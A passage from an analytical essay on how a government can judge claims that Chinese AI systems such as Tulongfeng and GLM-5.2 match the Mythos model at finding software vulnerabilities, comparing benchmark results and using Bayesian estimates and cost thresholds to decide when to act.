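Suppose a government initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that a company had a system like Mythos. It also thought the company would have a 90 percent chance of producing evidence like this if it had such a system, and a 50 percent chance if it didn't. After seeing the evidence, the government should raise its estimate only to 31 percent.

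In November the Yangtse Evening Post published newer figures. *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (徐, 2026) reports more than 15,000 flaws and a score of 99.4 percent on CyberGym, a public benchmark. The score is for reproducing flaws, which is easier than finding unknown ones. 360 could provide much better evidence by letting outsiders choose a program for Tulongfeng to search, or by publishing hash commitments to its findings before anyone else reports them.

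### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to Asokan (2026), in *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*, The Wall Street Journal reported on June 26 that the model matched Mythos at finding flaws.

It's less clear that Z.ai made this claim. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, writes that it did, but names no test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the company had published no cybersecurity scores for the model. Around the same time, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, predicted that a Chinese model in Mythos's class would arrive before 2027, which suggests he didn't think he had one yet.

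Many reports relied on a test that the security company Semgrep published in *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). The test measured how well models found one type of flaw, which lets a user see someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request. The F1 score combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reported flaws that are real. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37 percent with one Claude model and 28 percent with newer ones.

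Semgrep's results didn't include Mythos, despite the joke in the title. The company warned that the results came from one task, one dataset and one run. But the claim became stronger as others repeated it, and a table in Cyber Security News' *China's New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* listed Claude Code's scores as those of Mythos.

The test was also a poor way to rank models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20 percent without Semgrep's specialised software and 61 percent with it. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored only 26.8 percent when Semgrep reran the test in August. Most of the flaws GLM-5.2 reported were real, but it missed 84 percent of the flaws in the test.

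Other evaluators tested the model more thoroughly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it directly with Mythos Preview.

| Evaluator | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| CAISI | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| AISI | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Stalled after about step 11 | Averaged 22 steps |

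CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and AISI's results on short tasks agree.

None of these three tests directly measures how well a model finds unknown flaws in real software. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer because it includes a set of challenges involving open-ended research on real targets. GLM-5.2 made some progress on these challenges but solved none. It also failed every challenge that required a long series of steps.

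CAISI is part of the American government, so a Chinese official might suspect it of making an American model look better. But anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat that half of the comparison. The scores for Mythos are harder to check because Anthropic restricts access to the model. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do.

Suppose a government starts with a 20 percent estimate that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos. It thinks a model that matched Mythos would have a 60 percent chance of beating Claude Code on Semgrep's test, and a weaker model would have a 40 percent chance. GLM-5.2's win in June should then raise the estimate to 27 percent. Suppose the government also thinks a model that matched Mythos would score as badly as GLM-5.2 did on CAISI's Chrome test only 5 percent of the time, while a weaker model would do so 80 percent of the time.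 That score should then lower the estimate to about 2 percent.

That estimate would soon have been out of date. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said the model had more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploitation benchmarks. The company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay is weak evidence, because a company with a less capable model could easily have done the same, but publishing the weights let anyone test the claim. By October GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. A government that had dismissed the June headlines would have been right about GLM-5.2 but would have had only a few months to prepare.

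### How sure to be before acting

A government can act before settling on a single answer about whether a rival's claim is true. Suppose that repairing its most important software early would cost 5 and prevent a loss of 50 if the claim were true. The repairs are worthwhile if the chance that the claim is true is above 10 percent. If a diplomatic concession would cost 40 and prevent the same loss, it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 80 percent.

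With the estimate for Tulongfeng at 31 percent, the government should repair its software and refuse the concession. A better test would also be worth paying for, since a result that moved the estimate above 80 percent or below 10 percent would change one of those decisions.
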